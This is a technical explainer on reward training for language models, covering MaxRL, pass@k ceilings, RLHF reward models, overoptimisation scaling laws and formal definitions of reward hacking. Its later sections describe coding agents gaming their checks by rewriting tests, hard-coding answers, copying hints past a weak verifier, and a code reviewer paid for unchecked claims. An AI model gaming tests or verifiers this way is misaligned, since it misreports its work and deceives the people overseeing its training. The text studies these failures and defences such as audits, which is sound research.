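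The longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports training a small network to find paths through a million mazes. GRPO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. In another experiment, a model with 360 million parameters trained repeatedly on a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO improved faster at first and reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 passes and was still improving when the experiment ended at 50.

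The largest experiment trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Training lasted 1,000 steps, with 16 solutions sampled per problem at each update. On four sets of test problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt. Its advantage was clearer with many attempts, where it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same chance of finding a correct solution. That saving is useful only if a verifier can pick out a correct solution from the samples.

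These results come from the method's developers, and the models are small by current standards. The method also requires rewards of 0 or 1, so it does not yet apply directly to a graded score such as BLEU or a human rating.

### Whether the base model sets a second ceiling

Reward training can raise single-attempt accuracy by teaching a model to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects by measuring pass@k for large k. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

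The researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained, mostly with GRPO. Both models in each pair had the same prompts and sampling settings. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already had some instruction training.

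Yue and colleagues also followed one training run. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on the same problems steadily fell.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in only 0.1%. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, for an average pass@256 of 99.7%. The trained model almost certainly solves A but has only a 23% chance of solving B, so its average is 61%.

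With 10,000 attempts, the trained model in this example would almost certainly still solve B. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that some correct solutions have become rarer, though the model may still be able to produce them. A high pass@256 also does not mean that a model can solve a problem in any useful sense. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts.

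A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model answered correctly only on rare attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. For the trained model the figure was 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Lucky guesses also cannot easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

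Part of the gap arises because the trained model's answers are less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the reasoning was not new to the base model. That test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

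*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it chose its most probable words, and right afterwards. When sampled, the original model solved every one of them within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Short training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

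Others dispute that the base model sets a firm limit. Nvidia researchers argued in ProRL (2025) that much longer training on varied tasks can produce solutions that the base model does not find even with many samples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a narrower theoretical argument that a reward for final answers also favours sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to end in a correct answer.

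Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are soundly reasoned. Of those, 90% reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the unsound ones. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of 1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, although the verifier never checks the reasoning. The theorem does not establish whether the model could already reason that way, so it does not settle whether there is a ceiling.

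The MaxRL experiments are more direct evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. GRPO reduced pass@k at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but MaxRL beat both the base model and the GRPO model in 7 of 8 combinations of model and test set. The fall in pass@k therefore depends at least partly on how training weights the problems. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems may contribute to the fall, although they have not tested this in detail. Yue and colleagues found little difference between the six training algorithms they tried, which did not include MaxRL.

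*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate as unresolved. But the evidence shows that common reward training, at the scale of these experiments, improves accuracy mostly by making rare successes reliable. This can still be a large practical gain, since most users want one good answer and have no verifier to pick a correct one out of 256. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, no trained model's single-attempt accuracy came within 40 percentage points of the base model's pass@256, so if the base model is a ceiling, these models were still far below it.

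### When no sample succeeds

Reward training has trouble with problems that the model almost never solves. In GRPO, if every solution in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. MaxRL makes no update either, because it only changes how successes are weighted and the group has none. With a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 solutions contains a correct one 15% of the time. At 0.1% this falls to 1.6%, and at 0.01% to 0.16%.

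Go programs avoid this difficulty by playing against themselves. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce wins to learn from. A mathematics problem is just as hard when the model is weak, so a weak model may produce no correct answers to learn from.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a model needs. The researchers trained small networks on millions of simulated games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A key that fails once may have jammed, but after two failures the hammer is often the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching tools at that point, then trained the networks further with a version of GRPO.

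When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even reduced the small probability that the networks had assigned to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that switched and won. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. The researchers then gave 20 of the cases that had seemed hopeless four or eight times as much training. Their formula predicted that 15.1 would learn, and 15 did. A behaviour that a model seems unable to learn may therefore only need more training, although a switch ten times rarer still would have needed about 40 times the original amount for a 50%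 chance of being learned.

Larger groups did not help when the total number of attempts stayed the same. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. This is compatible with MaxRL's gains from larger groups in the maze experiment, where the total number of attempts grew too.

A model can improve on a problem it has never solved in training by learning from successes on other problems, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. In one run, the network never tried the alternative tool for a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. These networks had at most 85 million parameters and were trained in an artificial world, so the threshold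 of 35 groups may not apply to large language models.

This kind of transfer offers a way past the base model's apparent limit. A curriculum can start with problems that the model sometimes solves, then move to harder ones as its pass rate rises. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve with the same large number of samples. Imitation can also get past the limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k they tested, because the teacher supplied correct solutions that the student would rarely have found.

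### The strongest commercial models

Yue and colleagues could run their comparison because both the base models and the trained versions were public. Outside researchers usually cannot repeat it on the strongest commercial models, because the developers keep the base models private.

Much of these models' skill at mathematics may come from reward training with verifiers, but larger base models, better demonstrations, and more computing power for each answer may also account for much of it. The developers publish too little about their training to separate these causes.

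## Summaries and chat answers scored by a learned model of human preference

Summaries have no verifier, but people can usually say which of two is better, even if they could not write a formula for quality. Developers therefore collect many comparisons, train a network to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The network is called a reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is a proxy because the network predicts people's choices imperfectly and people sometimes choose badly.

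### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Their reward model was a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. If a person preferred summary y₁ to summary y₂, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

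This is the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which takes σ of that difference as the probability that a person prefers y₁. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The loss depends only on differences, so Stiennon and colleagues could shift all the scores, and they set the average for human-written summaries to zero.

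The policy first learns to summarise by imitation. It then trains with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits each update by clipping, as GRPO does. The reward for a summary is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the imitation-trained policy it started from. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is KL(π‖π₀), so β is the price of moving away from the starting point. The penalty stops the policy from settling on a single way of answering. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more reliable.

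The policy that maximises this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r/β). Suppose π₀ produces two summaries equally often, with scores of 1 and 0. The best policy then produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if β = 1, and 99.995% of the time if β = 0.1.

### Better than the human-written summaries, then worse

The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues also collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from paid labellers, whom they trained and monitored closely. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

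Labellers preferred the summaries of a large imitation-trained model to those written by Reddit users only 43% of the time. For a model one tenth the size, trained on human feedback, the figure was 61%. The imitation-trained model therefore did worse than the people it imitated, as the imitation ceiling would suggest, while the feedback-trained model did better. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model about 65% of the time, down roughly five points.

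The comparison does not show that judging summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them. The judgements took thousands of hours to collect, and the researchers did not have the resources to spend as long on careful new summaries for an imitator to copy.

When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when a person improved a summary by shortening it, that model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76%. A smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where users tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

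A policy optimised heavily enough against the reward model can exploit such errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. After heavier optimisation they liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called overoptimisation, when the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls.

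The researchers also optimised ROUGE, the measure of word overlap from the headline experiments, by picking the highest-scoring of many samples. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved, much as BLEU gains in translation came without gains in human ratings. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the imitation-trained models' summaries, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on those of a feedback-trained model.

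### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

The reward model learns everything it knows about preferences from the comparisons, so a policy could in principle learn from them directly. The formula for the best policy shows how. Rearranging it gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

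−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method reach the same best policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the optimum in both cases. In practice, though, the two-stage method usually works better.

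The researchers trained open language models called Pythia on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO as the optimiser in every case. The offline version trained on the human comparisons directly. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them. The best and worst summaries became a new training pair. OpenAI's model GPT-4o judged the results. The online version won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human data.

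Extra training did not explain this, because a second pass over the human comparisons with the same number of updates helped less. Better control of the KL divergence did not fully explain it either, since both versions used the same penalty.

Redundant data can sometimes make a problem easier to solve, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku puzzle that already has only one solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts in online training, but performance barely changed. They also tested the suggestion that reward models make better use of varied data, by building a narrow dataset from one policy's summaries and having GPT-4o choose the preferred ones. Online training still improved the offline policy.

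Reward models generalised better to new kinds of summary than the rewards implied by a DPO policy. They also predicted held-out comparisons of familiar kinds of summary more accurately, even though both started from the same network and used the same data. Their better generalisation therefore also needed explaining.

The explanation that survived is that judging a summary can be easier to learn than writing one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A model that judges a route only has to check whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a model that produces one has to learn the best direction in every cell. If a network needs fewer examples to learn simpler functions, it will learn the judge sooner. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple judge, while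 DPO searches all policies.

One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size. The researchers also tested cases where judging was no easier than writing. With summaries of only two words, where there is little to plan, online training gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing with ROUGE-L as the reward, where a judge has to know the human reference for each post and a writer who knew it could copy it.

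These tests support the explanation without proving it. Nobody measured how complex the learned judges and writers were, and two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. Even if it is correct, overoptimisation remains a danger, because a judge that is easy to learn can still be wrong about unfamiliar outputs.

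### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the chosen answers' distribution from the original policy depends only on n, provided no two answers have the same score.

Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

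KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. Doubling n therefore adds only about 0.69 once n is large. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8, and best-of-60,000 has one of 10.

### Two laws of overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the true reward.

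Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let the initial policy's average gold reward be zero. The gold reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

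If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, for example, the gold reward is d − 0.2d². Its slope is 1 − 0.4d, so it peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence, d², is 6.25. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Samples, n | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain in gold reward comes from the first few samples, and it declines slowly after the peak. With these coefficients, the gold reward would return to zero only at a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples.

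For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a gold reward of 1.36 at d = 2.7, where the KL divergence is 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because some changes to a policy raise it without affecting either reward. The two methods' gold rewards were closer at the same proxy reward than at the same KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

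Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward the policy could reach at each divergence but did not change the gold reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

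### Why the true reward eventually falls

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Among answers whose proxy reward is 2 points above average, the expected gold reward is 1 point above average, and the other point is noise. Selecting answers with higher proxy rewards therefore still raises the expected gold reward, by half as much as the proxy reward increases.

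Gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors change as the answers change. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to failures of this kind. They attribute part of the gap between the initial slopes of proxy and gold reward to noise.

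Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers should therefore help, much as DAgger helped the kart driver by labelling the situations it had reached. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each, Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

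Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labels but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the labels reward a good appearance, a reward model that matches them perfectly will reward it too. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, human labellers also saw quality rise and then fall, which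 is reassuring about the shape of the curve.

### How the limit depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. If a policy has learned from M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, then

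average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about the rest, so at best it can find the highest reward among those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The part with K limits how strongly a policy can favour good answers while staying near its starting point.

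With p = 1% and 60,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.1 and the bound is 3.8σ. Allowing a KL divergence above 7.1 does not raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 9.4 and the bound to 4.3σ, an increase of only 15%. The matching number of best-of-n samples would also grow about tenfold, because log n is close to K + 1.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

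The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, though weaker for the square root specifically. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root was more clearly the better fit for the two larger proxies when the labels were exact. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it does not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. It used no human labels and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

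The theory also explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. It gives an upper limit on what the best use of the data could achieve, whereas a real reward model can give high scores to bad answers that are unlike any in its data.

### When every improvement in the proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and the true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable.

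In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 1.2 points on both the true reward and the proxy. Another policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns a true reward of 2 but a proxy reward of only 1. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

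Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. A policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. Treat each reward as a vector R, with one entry for each situation and action, and keep only the part along directions in which a policy can change. Then consider a small change in the direction

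R₁/‖R₁‖ − R₂/‖R₂‖.

This raises R₁ and lowers R₂ unless the two vectors point the same way, in which case both rewards rank every policy identically. If the policy can move freely in every direction, any non-constant proxy whose vector points a different way from the true reward's is hackable.

The theorem assumes a continuous range of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a companion result for finite sets of policies, showing that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, unless the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. But this proves only that such a proxy exists. To construct it, designers would already need to know a good deal about the true reward.

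The definition also counts any harmful change from one policy to another, however small the harm and however unlikely training is to make that change. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was surely hackable in this sense, yet moderate optimisation against it produced better summaries. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and leave open when limited optimisation of a hackable proxy is safe.

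### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the imitation-trained policy in RLHF. The proxy reward need only correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earned. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving, but optimising it made journey times worse.

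Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting the distance from the base policy can guarantee an improvement. The distance they use is the χ² divergence, the base policy's average of (π/π_base − 1)². To see why it matters, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can change the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

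gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-4 then guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations in true reward, and best-of-16 guarantees at least 0.19. For best-of-100 the bound is −2.1, which allows a large loss. The gain at n = 100 would be about 2.0 if the errors were independent noise, but the bound covers the worst pattern of errors compatible with the correlation.

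The KL divergence between two policies can be small even when the χ² divergence is large. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in a million prompts and a new policy gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but the χ² divergence is 100. If the reward model badly overrates that answer, a KL penalty would do little to prevent the change.

In tasks with many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different situations, as they did for the kart. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as differences in how they act there. They tested this penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. In every setting, it gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone.

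The guarantee depends on knowing r, which requires some measurement of the true reward. People can rate a sample of the base policy's answers, but those ratings, like any labels, can be wrong if people are easily misled. The base policy also has to be good enough to be worth staying close to.

### Quantilisers

Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, as another way to avoid reward hacking. A quantiliser ranks the outputs of a trusted policy by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, a developer could sample 1,000 answers, keep the 10 highest-scoring ones and choose one at random.

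No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If h(y) is the harm an output does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantiliser = Σ π_q(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_trusted(y) h(y).

If the trusted policy does an average of one unit of harm per million outputs, a quantiliser with q = 1% does an average of at most 100 units per million. This holds even if the reward model gives its highest scores to the most harmful outputs. Best-of-n has a similar bound, since it makes no output more than n times as likely.

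This guarantee holds even if the proxy and true rewards are uncorrelated, but it doesn't ensure any benefit. If the proxy is useless, the quantiliser can cause up to 1/q times the trusted policy's average harm without improving the answers. The bound is useful only if that average is very small, which is difficult to verify for rare disasters. If the trusted policy almost never produces an excellent answer, the quantiliser will seldom produce one unless q is small, which weakens the bound.

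The bound also covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilises each of ten successive actions with q = 10%, a sequence of actions can be up to 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Quantilising complete sequences restores the limit of 10, but the agent must then sample whole plans from the trusted policy and score them before it acts.

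## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that works on software tasks by reading files, writing code and running commands. Its reward in training often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the agent's code produces the expected outputs for particular inputs. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Tests are a proxy because they cover only some inputs. Suppose an agent must write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function passes, but so does one that only checks whether the year is divisible by four, although it gets 1900 wrong. A function that stores the answers for those three years also passes. All three functions earn a reward of 1, so training does not favour the correct one.

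A model answering a mathematics problem usually can't access the answer key, but a coding agent may be able to read or change the files that determine its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), puts rewriting tests and tampering with logs in a separate category because these exploits change the evaluation itself. Other common exploits include hard-coding answers, like the three stored years, and using a leaked solution.

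### Why training amplifies an exploit

Suppose only 10% of an agent's honest attempts at a task pass the tests, but 1% of all its attempts use an exploit that always passes. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109. With that average as the baseline, an exploit has an advantage of 0.891, while honest attempts average −0.009. Training therefore makes the exploit more likely. If each round of training doubled the exploit's odds, ten rounds would take it from 1% of attempts to 91%.

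An exploit that the model never samples gets no reinforcement, as with the untried tools in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments. But a training run as large as R1-Zero's samples 5.3 million solutions, so an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per solution would turn up about 53 times.

Exploits can also spread when they are no more reliable than honest work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They call every accepted wrong answer a hack, so their definition includes innocent mistakes like the leap-year function that fails on 1900.

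Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are hacks. The share of answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward does not depend on q. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the reward improves by 20 percentage points and the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

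p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks replace correct answers among those the verifier accepts, and the right side is the correctness gained as it accepts more answers overall.

Whether q grows depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of answer. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected answers. Each is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that kind of answer more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and very small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

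(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. This could happen if learning the format of a good answer helped the model copy a wrong one. The second term is never negative, and arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how often the model already produces them.

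The simplest case is a model with one adjustable score for each kind of answer. The log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then grows at a rate of

(1 − p)(share of hacks − share correct).

Whichever kind of accepted answer starts out more common pulls further ahead. With 20% correct answers, 30% hacks and 50% rejected, the hacks gain on the correct answers at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Correct answers still become more common, because both kinds grow at the expense of rejected ones. With 35% correct answers, 60% hacks and only 5% rejected, few rejected answers are left to replace, and further training makes correct answers rarer.

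The same pattern appeared in simulations of a simple decision task. When 10% of accepted answers were hacks at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### A checker that reads two digits

Moya and colleagues then tested a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint.

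The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Correct answers and hacks were equally common in the imitation data, so frequency alone does not explain why hacks came to dominate. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than solving the task, since it works the same way on every prompt. The experiment shows how strongly training can amplify an exploit, but not how a model discovers one, because the researchers supplied both the exploit and the hint.

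We cannot detect this kind of failure from the training record alone. Imagine two worlds with the same verifier, where every accepted answer is correct in the first but some are wrong in the second. If training starts from the same parameters and makes the same random choices, the model sees the same prompts, writes the same answers and receives the same rewards in both. The records are therefore identical, so a monitor that uses only those records cannot distinguish the two worlds. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends only on the policy and its starting point.

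The theorem assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about the task. A person who reads the digit rules can easily see that an answer is wrong. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit, and they use audits to correct training. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the hacks that auditors have found. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g. The corrected version moves them along

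g − λ(h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Moving against h makes the audited hacks less likely. The part in brackets removes any component of h that lies along g, so the correction leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or hacked, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of the model's answers to new prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited. Random audits can replace complete ones if each hack they find is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited. For example, if one answer in four is audited, each hack found counts four times. The estimate is then right on average, but auditing fewer answers makes it noisier.

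The formal guarantee requires accurate audits that cover all the hacks the model produces, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Real tests sometimes reject correct code, and auditing a long program takes far more work than checking a row of digits.

### Paying for claims that tests cannot confirm

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this affects a model that reviews code. The model can call a program buggy and give an input on which it fails, and a checker can confirm this by running the program. The model can also call the program correct, but this claim is rewarded without being checked, so the model always gets the reward when it calls a buggy program correct.

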